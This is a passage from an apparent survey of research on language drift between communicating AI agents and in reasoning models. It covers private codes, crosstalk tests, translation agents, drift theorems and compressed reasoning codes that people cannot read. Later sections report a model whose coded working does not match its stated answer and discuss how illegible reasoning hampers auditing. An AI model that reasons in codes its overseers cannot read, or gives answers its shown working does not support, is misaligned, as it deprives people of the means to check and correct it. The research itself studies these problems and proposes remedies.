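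A third possibility is that the pair developed a private language. Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, found that this happens in the same game if two agents learn from each other for too long. Their sentences stop making sense to people while the questioner's guesses keep improving. One question read "do you recognize the guy and age is the adult?" To prevent this, the researchers trained one questioner with three answerers, or one answerer with three questioners, and switched partners at random between batches of pictures. A phrase that only one partner understood then earned less reward. The agents identified pictures as well as before, and human judges found their conversations more relevant and coherent, but the judges only read the conversations and did not take part in them.

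A private language is an unlikely explanation for the GuessWhich result. People who read the jointly trained agents' conversations understood them well enough to guess better. The trained questioner also needed 4.7 guesses with both its trained partner and the imitation-only answerer. If it had come to rely on a code, it should have done worse with the imitation-only answerer, which never learned it. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the imitation-only answerer is an earlier stage of the trained partner, so the two still have much in common.

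### Codes that don't combine like words

Das and colleagues' agents started with English. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, studied the language agents invent when they start with meaningless symbols. They used a game small enough that the language could be decoded. It has 64 objects, one for every combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. The answerer sees an object, and the questioner has to report two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. In each of two rounds, the questioner sends one symbol and the answerer sends one back.

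With 64 symbols each, the agents scored 100% on the objects they had trained with. The answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object. For a red filled triangle, it sent 14 then 31, or 40 then 1. Neither symbol in a pair meant "red" or "triangle", so knowing the code for a red filled triangle would not help anyone name a red filled square. On objects held back from training, the questioner got both attributes right only 25.6% of the time.

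Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabulary to three symbols for the questioner and twelve for the answerer, exactly enough for one symbol per attribute and one per value. But the questioner used its first symbol to indicate which two attributes it needed, and the answerer again used its two replies as a single code, in which the second had no meaning without the first. Accuracy on new objects rose to 38.5%.

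Finally, the researchers left the answerer with four symbols and erased its memory after each round. It could no longer split a code over two replies, because it didn't know whether it was giving the first or the second. Each reply had to make sense as an answer to the current question. The questioner now used X to ask about colour, Y for shape and Z for style, and the answerer's symbols had these meanings for the first two:

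| Reply | After X (colour) | After Y (shape) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | triangle |
| 2 | purple | square |
| 3 | green | circle |
| 4 | red | star |

The questioner learns that an object is a red square by sending Y and getting 2, then sending X and getting 4. This code can describe combinations the agents have never seen, and accuracy on new objects rose to 74.4%. All three codes worked perfectly in training, so the reward did not favor the one that resembles language.

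As in the signalling game, even the last code would be useless to a stranger, because it is one of 82,944 equally good codes with the same structure. There are 3! ways to match questions to attributes and (4!)³ ways to match replies to values, and 3! × (4!)³ = 82,944. People would still have to learn the code, although restricting the agents made it easier to learn.

### The crosstalk test

Agents can turn English into an arbitrary code too, even without training together. *CoDraw* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which a teller sees a clip art scene and a drawer tries to reproduce it from the teller's messages. A score from 0 to 5 measures how closely the two scenes match. The researchers collected about 10,000 conversations between people and built two very simple agents from them. For each piece of clip art, the teller agent finds the most similar piece that someone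 placed in the recorded games and copies the message sent just before that placement. The drawer agent finds the recorded message closest in spelling to the one it receives and places the piece that followed it.

When both agents used the same recordings, they outscored people. The drawer could look up the message the teller had copied, so the message served as an index into their shared recordings. In one game, the teller mentioned a swing set that wasn't in the scene. When this kind of drawer instead received messages that people had written for new scenes, it scored 0.94.

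Kim and colleagues therefore proposed a test they call crosstalk. They split the training data in half, train a teller on one half and a drawer on the other, and then pair them. If reinforcement learning requires a partner, they train a complete pair on each half and swap partners for the test. This is a stricter form of cross-play, since the agents have neither practised together nor memorised the same examples. The table gives the scores under crosstalk, along with scores for the same tellers with people:

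| Teller | With machine drawer | With human drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Copies recorded messages | 3.08 | 3.21 |
| Neural network, imitation only | 2.67 | 2.69 |
| Also trained to track what has been drawn | 3.02 | 3.04 |
| Also trained by reinforcement | 3.67 | 3.65 |
| Messages people wrote for the same scene, replayed | 3.39 | 3.83 |
| Live person | not tested | 4.17 |

The four machine tellers ranked the same in crosstalk as they did with people, and their scores were nearly the same. Unlike in GuessWhich, reinforcement learning helped about as much with people as with machines. The researchers had updated only the teller and kept its drawer fixed, so people played with the agent that had improved.

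The machine drawer did better with the best machine teller (3.67) than with the replayed human messages (3.39), while people did better with the human messages (3.83) than with the machine teller (3.65). The teller had learned which messages a drawer of this design handles well. Crosstalk removes codes that depend on a particular partner or data set but, like other cross-play tests, it doesn't remove habits that all the machines share.

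It also can't detect when both machines lack the same skill. None of the machine drawers could send messages, and the machine tellers ignored any they received. Human drawers usually replied with a single word such as "ok", but they sometimes asked questions, such as whether a tree trunk should be high or low. Many who played with a machine teller complained that its instructions were unclear or that it couldn't answer their questions. People couldn't get answers from replayed messages either, and they scored 0.34 points lower with them than with a live partner. If being unable to answer questions lowered the machine teller's score by the same amount, that would explain about two thirds of the gap between its score and a live person's.

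## When only the final answer is rewarded: translation agents and reasoning models

It is hard to measure how far a bargaining or picture-guessing agent's English has drifted, because a good question or offer can take many forms. Translation has a more definite target. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) trained two agents to translate French into German through English, and rewarded them only for the German translation.

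Reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, often learn in a similar way. Their developers reward the final answer, so the working can change as freely as the English did.

### English on the way to German

The first agent reads a French sentence and writes an English one. The second agent sees only the English and writes German. Lee and colleagues first trained each as an ordinary translation program on translated TED talks, then trained the two together on captions for about 30,000 pictures. The second agent learned to produce the correct German from whatever English it received, and the first received more reward when the second assigned a higher probability to the correct German. The researchers also had English captions written by people, but used them only for testing.

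They measured both steps with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's words and phrases match those of a human translation. The language model and image terms in the table are two remedies they tried.

| Training on captions | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second agent only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents, rewarded for German | 12.38 | 24.51 |
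| With image term | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| With general language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| With general language model and images | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| With language model of captions | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| With language model of captions and images | 26.24 | 27.86 |

When both agents learned with nothing to prevent drift, the German score rose by about 8 points and the English score fell by almost 15. Most of the gain in German did not depend on the change in English, because training only the second agent raised the German score by 6 points. Letting the English drift added about 2 more.

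One French caption described an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. The first agent's English began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times. The second agent had learned to get "man" from a message that didn't contain the word, so its German still described an older man looking at the table, although it changed his black jacket to a black shirt.

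In another run, the agents used "punk" to mean "child". Nothing in the training data connected the two words, but "punk" appeared in 15 of the 35 test captions where a person had written "child". A person who read "a punk sitting" would not picture a child. A habit like this can start by accident, as a convention does between the urn players. Once the second agent has learned to translate "punk" as the German for "child", the first gets more reward by using it again.

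### Fluent English can still be wrong

Lee and colleagues' first remedy was to reward English that a separate language model found probable. Their second was to reward English that matched the picture, as judged by a program trained to pair pictures with captions. With both terms, the first agent's reward was

$$R=\log p_B(\text{German}\mid\text{English})+\beta_{LM}\log p_{LM}(\text{English})+\beta_G\log p_G(\text{picture}\mid\text{English}).$$

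Here p_B is the probability the second agent gives to the correct German translation, p_LM is the probability the language model gives to the English message, and p_G is the probability the picture program gives to the right picture. The two β's set how much each extra term counts.

The language model sees the English without the French, so it can't tell whether the message is true. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a message that should mean "2 elephants and 1 lion". A language model would be happy with "democracy is a political system", whereas the picture program would favour something like "a pair of elephants and a large feline". (A KL penalty is stricter in this respect, because its reference model sees the same input as the agent.)

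The results fit this explanation. With a general language model, the agent described the man at the table in fairly normal English but left out that his jacket was black. Adding pictures brought the colour back. The agent used the same adjectives as a human translator of the talks 32% of the time after plain joint training, 21% with the language model, and 33% with both the language model and pictures. Training with the language model had favoured common words over informative ones.

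But the choice of language model mattered more than the pictures. Replacing the general model, trained on Wikipedia, with one trained on captions raised the English score by 3.4 points, while adding pictures to the general model raised it by 2.0. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning typical caption wording, which BLEU rewards as well as correct meaning. Lee and colleagues didn't ask people to read the English or translate from it.

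### Seeded iterated learning

Many tasks have no pictures to check the words against. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, proposed a method that needs no pictures and, once the agents have learned to translate, no more human text. It repeats these steps:

1. Copy the current agents, the students, to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task for a limited number of steps. They get better at it, and their English begins to drift.
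3. Have the first teacher translate a set of French captions into English.
4. Train the first student to imitate those translations, also for a limited number of steps.
5. Hold the first student's English fixed while the second student learns to read it. These students start the next round.

The idea comes from research on how languages change as one generation learns from another. A learner who sees only a few examples picks up regular patterns more easily than exceptions, so the exceptions tend to disappear. If a teacher has only just started writing "punk" for some children, a student trained only briefly may not pick up the change and may keep the better translation. Starting each student from the previous one, instead of from scratch, preserves what the previous student learned about English and the task.

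Lu and colleagues ran the translation game with a different training algorithm, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the table above. Ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and left the English score roughly unchanged.

They also looked for signs that imitation filtered out the drift. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's. In a toy game with made-up words, students that copied their teachers' exact probabilities for every word kept less of the original language the longer they imitated, as we would expect if close copying passed on the teachers' drift.

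The method limits drift but doesn't remove the incentive for it. When the researchers stopped using it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and returned to ordinary training, the English score soon dropped while the German score kept rising. The method was also better at preserving fluency than at improving accuracy. By the end, the language model assigned the English a higher probability than at the start, but a picture program was no better at finding the right picture from it.

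### When to use human examples

A more common remedy is to keep training on human examples, as the bargaining researchers did. Lu and colleagues tried this in the translation game by adding a loss for failing to predict human translations. With a small weight on this loss, the German score was nearly as good as with seeded iterated learning, but the English drifted. With a large weight, the English score was 1.2 points better, but the German score was 3.6 points worse.

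In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), which trained agents for longer, those that kept practising on human examples did well for about 150,000 steps, and then their English suddenly collapsed. Giving the human examples more weight only delayed the collapse. Around the time it happened, the human examples and the task began to push the first agent's parameters in opposite directions. This may be because the human examples came from talks while the task used captions, but the researchers didn't establish the cause.

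Seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse, but its agents gave lower probabilities to translations that people had written. The researchers then combined the methods. The teachers trained on human examples as well as the task, and the students imitated only the teachers. This produced the best English scores without a collapse. The agents also predicted human translations better than agents trained with seeded iterated learning alone, though not as well as agents that had kept practising on human examples directly.

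Human examples are also more useful at the start of training than at the end. In *On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) had some agents imitate examples first and then practise together, while others did the reverse. Imitating first worked better, both in a game with made-up words and in one where a listener used an English caption to pick one picture out of ten.

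They give three reasons. Two agents that start with random messages may never find a useful language. Any language they do find usually has little in common with the human one. And correcting such a language a few words at a time can break it. Suppose two agents have learned to use ten words for ten shapes, with word 1 for the square and word 6 for the circle. In the human language, word 1 means circle. If the agents see a human example and change only word 1, then words 1 and 6 both mean circle and they have no word for the square. Agents that first learn the human meaning of word 1 can then use self-play to find sensible meanings for the rest.

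This problem remained even when Lowe and colleagues gave the agents an unrealistic advantage by training a listener on 50 made-up languages with the same structure as the target language. That listener still needed three times as many examples of the target language to reach 95% accuracy as a listener built from agents that had imitated first.

In the picture game, however, agents that imitated once and then only practised together did much worse than agents that alternated between the two. In the alternating runs, self-play usually made the listener worse at understanding human captions, and the next round of imitation more than made up for it. Lowe and colleagues suggest that a language has to both agree with the human examples and work in the game, and that alternating gradually finds one that does. Because the test captions came from people, these results are better evidence about understanding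 human language than a score between two agents, although nobody played the game live.

### A definition of drift for reasoning models

In a reasoning model, the working takes the place of the English message. The model writes it and then reads it back to produce an answer. Many developers train such models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if not. The reward does not depend on whether a person could follow the working.

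Sullivan and Koller study whether this alone can cause drift. Let x be a question, z the working and y the answer. If P_HL is the probability that people would write a given working and answer, and π is the model's probability, they define drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{HL}(z,y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z,y\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

A KL penalty averages over what the model writes. This definition averages over what people would write, so drift is large when the model almost never produces things that people often do. Nobody can compute P_HL, but we can still prove things about it. Sullivan and Koller assume that every possible text has some probability, however small, for people, for the model and in the training data. They then prove three theorems:

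- **Reward for answers allows unlimited drift.** From any starting model, there are sequences of models π₀, …, πₙ whose expected reward never falls and whose drift exceeds any limit: sup LD(πₙ) = ∞. The proof mixes the starting model with one that always writes the least human working followed by the best answer.
- **Imitation limits drift.** If a model imitates a fixed collection of texts and never becomes worse at predicting them, there is a finite number γ such that LD(πₙ) ≤ γ at every stage.
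- **A limit on drift limits reward.** Let R*(ε) be the highest expected reward of any model with drift of at most ε. For every ε there is a larger limit δ with R*(δ) > R*(ε).

The first two theorems are about what each kind of training permits. The bound γ could be enormous, and Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular imitation run may drift further than a particular reinforcement run, so they needed an experiment to see what happens in practice.

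### Three small models and their readers

Sullivan and Koller trained three small models, Llama and Gemma with about 1 billion parameters and Qwen with 1.5 billion, on arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. In separate runs, they trained each model by reinforcement learning, with reward for correct answers, and by imitation of worked solutions. They used five random seeds for each combination of model and method, for a total of 30 runs.

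To measure how easy the working was to follow, the researchers cut it off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three other small language models read each fragment without seeing the question and guessed the first model's final answer. A guess counted if it matched that answer, even if the answer was wrong. If other models can guess the answer from part of the working, the working probably uses words and numbers in a familiar way.

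The legibility figures below are areas under a curve of differences between the two kinds of training. A negative figure means the working was harder to follow after reinforcement than after imitation. The figures are useful for comparing models, but they are not percentages.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, first or last answer | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after imitation | 32% | 24% | 63% |
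| Accuracy after reinforcement | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Legibility, best version of each | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility, versions with similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Legibility to other runs of the same kind | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |

Reinforcement made the working harder to follow for Llama and Gemma but not for Qwen. Sullivan and Koller attribute this to the task being new to Llama and Gemma. Before training, all three models tended to answer a question and then invent more questions, so their last answer was often to a different problem. Counting a correct first or last answer, Qwen could already solve 61% of the problems. It mostly had to learn to stop after answering, and reinforcement could reward it for using methods it already had. Llama and Gemma could solve very few, so they had to find new methods. Because the reward didn't depend on the wording, their writing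 could change along with their methods.

This explanation is reasonable, but it is based on only three models. Qwen also differs from the others in its size and earlier training, either of which might have kept its reasoning readable. A more direct test would give one model some tasks it can already do and others it can't.

Solutions may also do badly on this test because they are slow to reach the point rather than hard to follow. After reinforcement learning, Llama often restated the facts of a problem before doing any arithmetic. If the first half of a solution repeats the question, a reader who sees only that half has less to go on, even if every sentence is clear.

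The paper's examples include some odd uses of language. To find two fewer than Aaron's 25 jewels, Llama wrote "2 - 25 = 23". Gemma had to add Lily's 50 friends to Amy's 70. It gave "Lily's total friends" as 50 + 50 = 100, then added 20 and got the right total of 120. A person can work out what happened in these cases, and Sullivan and Koller say that their small models never became as hard to read as some larger ones. They reproduce working from OpenAI's GPT-5 in which one full line is "Ear illusions."

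In the last row of the table, the readers were the other four runs of the same model with the same kind of training. For Llama and Gemma, runs trained by reinforcement understood each other less well than runs trained by imitation. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run's language drifts in its own direction, much as separately trained pairs settle on different signals. But the imitation runs were all trained on the same solutions, which gave them a common style, so they would probably understand each other better even if reinforcement had produced no new language.

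They also checked that the models were using their working. When they replaced the working with that from another problem, every model became less likely to give its original answer. They didn't test whether people found the working harder to follow.

Sullivan and Koller link drift to users' complaint that AI agents write in odd jargon. Their example, in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land," which means "Only owners can merge." The example illustrates the complaint but doesn't establish whether rewarding correct answers caused the jargon.

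### Does better reasoning have to be harder to read?

Sullivan and Koller conclude from their third theorem that limiting drift always requires giving up some performance. The theorem is correct, but its measure of drift counts any improvement in the answers as drift, whatever the answers look like.

Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time. A model copies their correct solutions word for word, in the same proportions, whenever it answers correctly, and copies their incorrect ones otherwise. The only thing that changes during training is how often it is right. If q is the chance that it answers correctly, its drift is

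$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{q}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{1-q}.$$

| Chance of a correct answer | Drift |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 |
| 99.99% | 0.60 |
| 100% | infinite |

Drift becomes infinite at 100% accuracy because people sometimes give a wrong answer and the model never does. It is also infinite for any model that always gives the same answer to a question, even if the model writes flawless English. So a limit on drift limits reward, as the theorem requires, but in this example a limit of 0.60 reduces the number of correct answers by one in ten thousand, and every solution reads as though a person wrote it.

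Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They acknowledge that drift may come entirely from the answers, but argue that this can't be harmless when people usually fail at the task. If the model writes the working that people normally write and still gets the right answer, it must be giving right answers after bad working, so the working no longer means what it seems to.

That is true if the working stays the same, but the model could write the working of the few people who succeed. Suppose one person in a hundred solves a problem. A model that copies such solutions 99% of the time has a drift of 4.5, far more than in the table, but its text is no harder to read than a good textbook. Sullivan and Koller's theorem therefore doesn't show that high reward requires unreadable text. It also gives no estimate of how much a particular limit would reduce the reward, as they point out,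 and they ran no experiment on this question.

The practical evidence is mixed. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that switched between English and Chinese as it worked through problems. Its developers discouraged this, which made the text more readable but worsened performance. Sullivan and Koller also cite a 2025 study in which Jose removed the unreadable parts of some models' reasoning, and the models did considerably worse.

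By contrast, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a small model that stopped reasoning in the intended language when it was rewarded only for accuracy. Adding a reward for staying in that language fixed the problem without reducing accuracy. The remedies for drift in the translation game also improved the German translations. Joint training had led the agents to a poor solution, and pushing them towards normal English helped them find a better one.

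*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a second model to keep a model's reasoning readable. During training, a frozen weaker model can take over from the stronger one partway through a solution, so the stronger model benefits from writing steps the weaker one can continue. Its word choice stayed closer to the weaker model's than it did after ordinary reinforcement learning. The method resembles the use of a frozen partner in the bargaining experiments and has a similar limitation, because reasoning that a small language model can continue is not necessarily easy for a person to follow.

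### Codes that models invent to save tokens

Some researchers deliberately give up readable language. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes time and costs money. Text meant only for another model, or for the model that wrote it, may not need full sentences.

Pei, Huang and Wang (2026), in *When LLMs Develop Languages*, had language models invent compact codes for reasoning. A model first reads solved problems and writes many candidate codes, each with its own symbols, grammar and rules. It tries them on new problems, and the researchers select solutions that are correct and short. The model then uses these solutions to write improved codes. After several rounds, it has a collection of codes to choose from for each new question. The whole process works through written instructions and never changes the model's parameters.

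With these codes, the model Qwen3-8B solved 86.8% of a set of competition maths problems using 257 tokens on average. With ordinary written reasoning, it solved 87.2% using 878 tokens. On a harder set, the codes lowered its accuracy from 46.1% to 43.7% and cut the number of tokens by nearly half.

Changing partners sometimes reduced accuracy. When Qwen3-8B used codes invented by a smaller model, it solved only 81.8% of the competition problems, which Pei and colleagues attributed to a mismatch of dialects. But the larger Qwen3-32B did as well with Qwen3-8B's codes as with ordinary reasoning, so a model can use codes it didn't invent.

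*Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more models and with people. The researchers told models to compress passages using any mix of abbreviations, symbols, emojis and languages, as long as another model could recover the meaning. University students answered fewer questions correctly from the compressed passages than from the originals, but Gemini 3.1 Pro remained accurate.

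How well a model understood a passage depended largely on which model had compressed it. On one reading test, Claude answered 94.9% of questions correctly from the original passages, 94.4% from GPT-5.4's compressed versions, and 76.6% from Kimi's. Kimi scored even lower on its own compressed passages, at 68.7%, so they weren't written in a private language that only Kimi could read. More likely, they had lost information or expressed it badly. When agents worked together using compressed messages, a pair of different models kept 99.7% of its usual score and a pair of identical models kept 96.6%.

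Unlike strangers in the signalling game, these models can read one another's codes without practice, because they learned from much of the same text and the codes reuse its abbreviations and symbols. Cross-play between models would therefore make the codes seem to work with strangers, even though people find them hard to read.

When a model reasons in a code people can't read, they can't check its reasoning for mistakes. Pei and colleagues give an example in which eight people sit round a table and no two of Alice, Bob and Eve may be neighbours. The model reasoned in ordinary English and got the number of seatings wrong, but a careful reader can see that it counted 720 seatings in which each of the three sits next to both of the others, which is impossible at a table of eight.

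In code, the model gave the correct answer, 1,440. Its working was one line that defined three quantities and multiplied them, but with the numbers filled in, the product is 7! × 4! × 5, or 604,800. The model's answer therefore didn't come from the calculation it wrote down. Someone who learned the code could discover this, but still wouldn't know where 1,440 came from.

Pei and colleagues recognise that compact codes could make models harder to audit, and they suggest having a smaller model write a readable explanation for the user. This would be easy for the seating problem. The other five people can sit in 4! = 24 ways, and Alice, Bob and Eve can then take three of the five gaps between them in 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ways, which gives 24 × 60 = 1,440. This explains the answer well, but the first model's working reached it in a different way.

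## Describing pictures: when fluent language misleads people and when it helps them

Some of the translation agents' errors were easy to spot, such as using "punk" for a child. But a person can read a true sentence in good English and still not learn from it what the trained partner does. The clearest examples come from the reference game, in which a speaker describes one picture from a set and a listener has to pick it out. The networks that learned to name photographs in 2016 played a version of this game with invented symbols.

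Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, used the game to compare several ways of training a speaker. Their pictures were clip art scenes, many showing two children called Mike and Jenny, and each scene had about six captions written by people. The speaker describes a target so that the listener can tell it from one other picture. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if the listener picks the target and −1 if it doesn't.

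The researchers first tried the game with people in both roles, using pairs of similar pictures. When the speaker sent a random caption of the target, the listener was right 81% of the time. When the speaker could see both pictures and choose the most helpful caption, the listener's accuracy rose to 97%. A program that writes only accurate captions can therefore still improve by learning which facts to mention.

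### Seven speakers and two kinds of listener

One speaker started with 100 meaningless symbols and learned only from the reward, so it had to invent a code. The others started from human captions. The plain captioning model imitated them and never received a reward. Reward fine-tuning trained that model further by reinforcement learning, with or without a KL penalty, which discourages the speaker from moving away from the original model. Another speaker learned from the reward and from captions at the same time. Two more used reranking, explained below.

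The listener learned alongside the speaker. After training, each speaker played with this listener and with people, who made 400 guesses per speaker. The table shows the share of correct guesses for similar pictures. Random guessing would score 0.50.

| Speaker | Trained listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| Invented code | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Captions only, no reward | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Reward fine-tuning, no KL penalty | 0.82 | 0.62 |
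| Reward fine-tuning, with KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Reward and captions together | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Product-of-experts reranking | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Noisy-channel reranking | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The speaker that did best with its trained listener was useless to people. Fine-tuning the captioning model on reward without a KL penalty raised its score with the trained listener by 0.05 but lowered its score with people by 0.16. Adding the penalty recovered less than half of that loss, so people still understood the original captioning model better.

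The fine-tuned speakers, like the original captioning model, saw only the target, while the reranking speakers saw both pictures. This disadvantage may explain why the fine-tuned speakers gained so little from the reward, but it can't explain why people understood them less well than before.

### Reranking: choosing a sentence without changing the language model

Reward fine-tuning changes the same parameters that hold the speaker's knowledge of English. Reranking avoids this by freezing the captioning model, which generates 20 candidate captions for the target. A second, smaller model takes both pictures as input and chooses one caption to send. The reward trains only this second model, so it can change which caption the speaker sends but not how the captioning model generates captions.

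The noisy-channel version scores a caption s for a target t by multiplying two probabilities:

$$\pi(s)\propto p(t\mid s,\text{both pictures})\times p(s\mid\text{target}).$$

The first probability is the speaker's estimate of how likely a listener is to pick the target after reading s, which the speaker learns from the reward. The second comes from the frozen captioning model and is high when s is a natural description of the target.

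Suppose Mike wears a hat in both pictures, but Jenny wears one only in the target. The captioning model gives "Mike has a hat" a probability of 0.6 and "Jenny has a hat" 0.4. A listener who reads the caption about Mike has to guess, so the chance of picking the target is 0.5. With the caption about Jenny, the chance is, say, 0.9. The scores are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for Mike's caption and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for Jenny's, so the speaker now chooses Jenny's.

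The product-of-experts version learns a score for how well each caption suits the two pictures together, rather than estimating what a listener would do. This gives it more freedom to associate words with pictures in unusual ways, and it did better with its trained listener (0.92) than with people (0.81). The noisy-channel version did slightly better with people. Both used a frozen captioning model, so freezing it doesn't guarantee that people will understand the speaker.

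Reranking also limits the speaker to the candidate captions. If none of the 20 mentions Jenny's hat, the speaker can't mention it. Lazaridou and colleagues expect this to be a serious problem with general language models, whose candidates may not suit the task at all.

### Three kinds of drift

The researchers divide language drift into three kinds:

| Kind | What changes | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
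| Structural | The message stops being normal English | "camping" repeated over and over | Probability under a language model that sees no picture |
| Semantic | The message doesn't fit the target | "the tent is in the tree", when it is on the ground | Probability under a captioning model that sees the target, and shared words with human captions |
| Pragmatic | The trained listener interprets the message differently from a person | "Mike has a hat", when he has one in both pictures | Trained listener's success minus people's |

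The first measure uses log probabilities, where lower values mean less likely text. The captioning model's messages averaged −8.6. After reward fine-tuning, the average was −442 without a KL penalty and −11.8 with one. The noisy-channel speaker averaged −10.0. By this measure, it and the penalised speaker wrote almost equally normal English, but people picked the right picture 86% of the time with the noisy-channel speaker and 69% with the penalised one.

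The measures of structural and semantic drift don't use the second picture, so they can't show whether a message distinguishes it from the target. The measure of pragmatic drift can, but it requires people to play the game. It is also rough, because the trained listener may do better or worse than people for other reasons, such as how well it recognizes what is in the pictures.

### When every sentence is true

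Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether pragmatic drift can occur without the other two kinds by limiting the speaker to captions that people had written for the target. Every message was therefore fluent and accurate. They used product-of-experts reranking, and the listener again learned alongside the speaker.

They trained three versions. In the first, both agents kept fixed image-recognition networks. In the second, the speaker's image network could change during training, and in the third, the listener's could as well.

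| What the reward could change, besides the listener's reading | Trained listener | People | Trained listener's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's choice of caption | 0.88 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| Also the speaker's image network | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| Also the listener's image network | 0.96 | 0.88 | +0.08 |

When the reward could change more of the two agents, they did better with each other, but the speaker did worse with people. In one game, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat" although Mike wore a hat in both pictures. A person could only guess, but the trained listener picked the target. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair had come to use the sentence to mean something more specific, such as that Mike had a yellow hat, or something unrelated, such as that the target was the darker picture.

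Five captions are more than enough for a pair to use a code like this. The choice among them can carry up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits, and the listener needs only one bit to choose between two pictures. The speaker might, for example, mention clothing when the target is the darker picture and an animal when it is the lighter one. A language model would still score the caption as good English, and a program that compared it with the target would score it as true.

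The test is good evidence that this can happen, but the harm was small. People still picked the right picture 88% of the time, compared with 81% when the speaker in the first human test sent random captions. If people again made 400 guesses per speaker, the drop from 92% to 88% is also close to what chance could produce. Some of the trained listener's improvement in the third version may have come from learning to see the pictures better, which wouldn't count as drift.

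### A listener that stays the same

A code like this needs a listener that can learn it, so Lazaridou and colleagues also tried training speakers with a fixed listener. They first taught it to understand human captions chosen to tell two pictures apart, then froze it.

| Speaker | People, after training with a learning listener | People, after training with the fixed listener | Fixed listener, after training with it |
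|---|---|---|---|
| Reward fine-tuning, with KL penalty | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Reward and captions together | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Product-of-experts reranking | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Noisy-channel reranking | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Three speakers did better with people and one did worse, but none of these changes is much larger than chance could produce. The fixed listener's scores also became less reliable for predicting people's scores. Before any speaker had trained with it, the two were often close, such as 0.63 for the listener and 0.62 for people with the unpenalised fine-tuned speaker. After the speakers had trained with it, the listener scored up to 0.12 higher than people, so the speakers had probably learned some habits that suited it in particular.

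Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, found such habits in a larger model. They trained Molmo, a model that handles both images and text, to describe an object in a photograph. A frozen copy of Molmo then marked a point as its guess at the object's location. In one version, the speaker earned reward for each word that moved this point closer to the object. After training, it put double spaces in 53% of its messages and sometimes split a word with a space. Wright and Suhr suspect that the extra symbols gave the listener more chances to find the object. The extra spaces sometimes confused the speech program that read the messages aloud to people. A speaker trained with a different reward occasionally sent bare coordinates, which Molmo had learned to read.

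They then replaced the listener with one trained to imitate how people's eyes move as they listen to a description. Under the same word-by-word reward, the double spaces disappeared. People found the object only slightly more often, 75.5% of the time from an average of 4.0 words, compared with 73.9% from 4.4 words for the speaker trained with the ordinary listener.

Training with the ordinary frozen listener raised people's success rate from 75.2% to 86.0% when the reward depended only on whether the listener found the object. But the descriptions also grew from 15.4 to 18.1 words, while people describing the same objects used only 3.4 words and achieved a success rate of 92.5%.

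### How people shorten descriptions

When people describe the same picture repeatedly, they usually need fewer words each time. "The one that looks like an ice skater with one leg out" may become "the skater". Psychologists call this a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between two people about how to refer to something. The pact is also a convention, because another short name would have worked as well.

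The agents came to use "Mike has a hat" as a code during training, so a person who joined them later had no way of knowing what it meant. Both partners understand "the skater" because they were there when the long description introduced it.

Language models don't usually shorten their messages like this without being told to. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs describe ten tangrams, abstract figures made of simple shapes, five times each. Pairs of people went from about 20 words per description to 6, but pairs of GPT-5 models only went from 58 to 56. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 wrote far shorter messages when told to shorten its descriptions each round, but not when told to be "informative but concise". Both partners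 in their games were models.

### Training a speaker to say less

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a speaker to shorten its descriptions without showing it any conversations in which people do so. They started with Gemma 3, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google, and had it play games with a listener built from the same model. In each game, the speaker describes four pictures five times each. Both agents see the earlier descriptions, the listener's guesses and the right answers.

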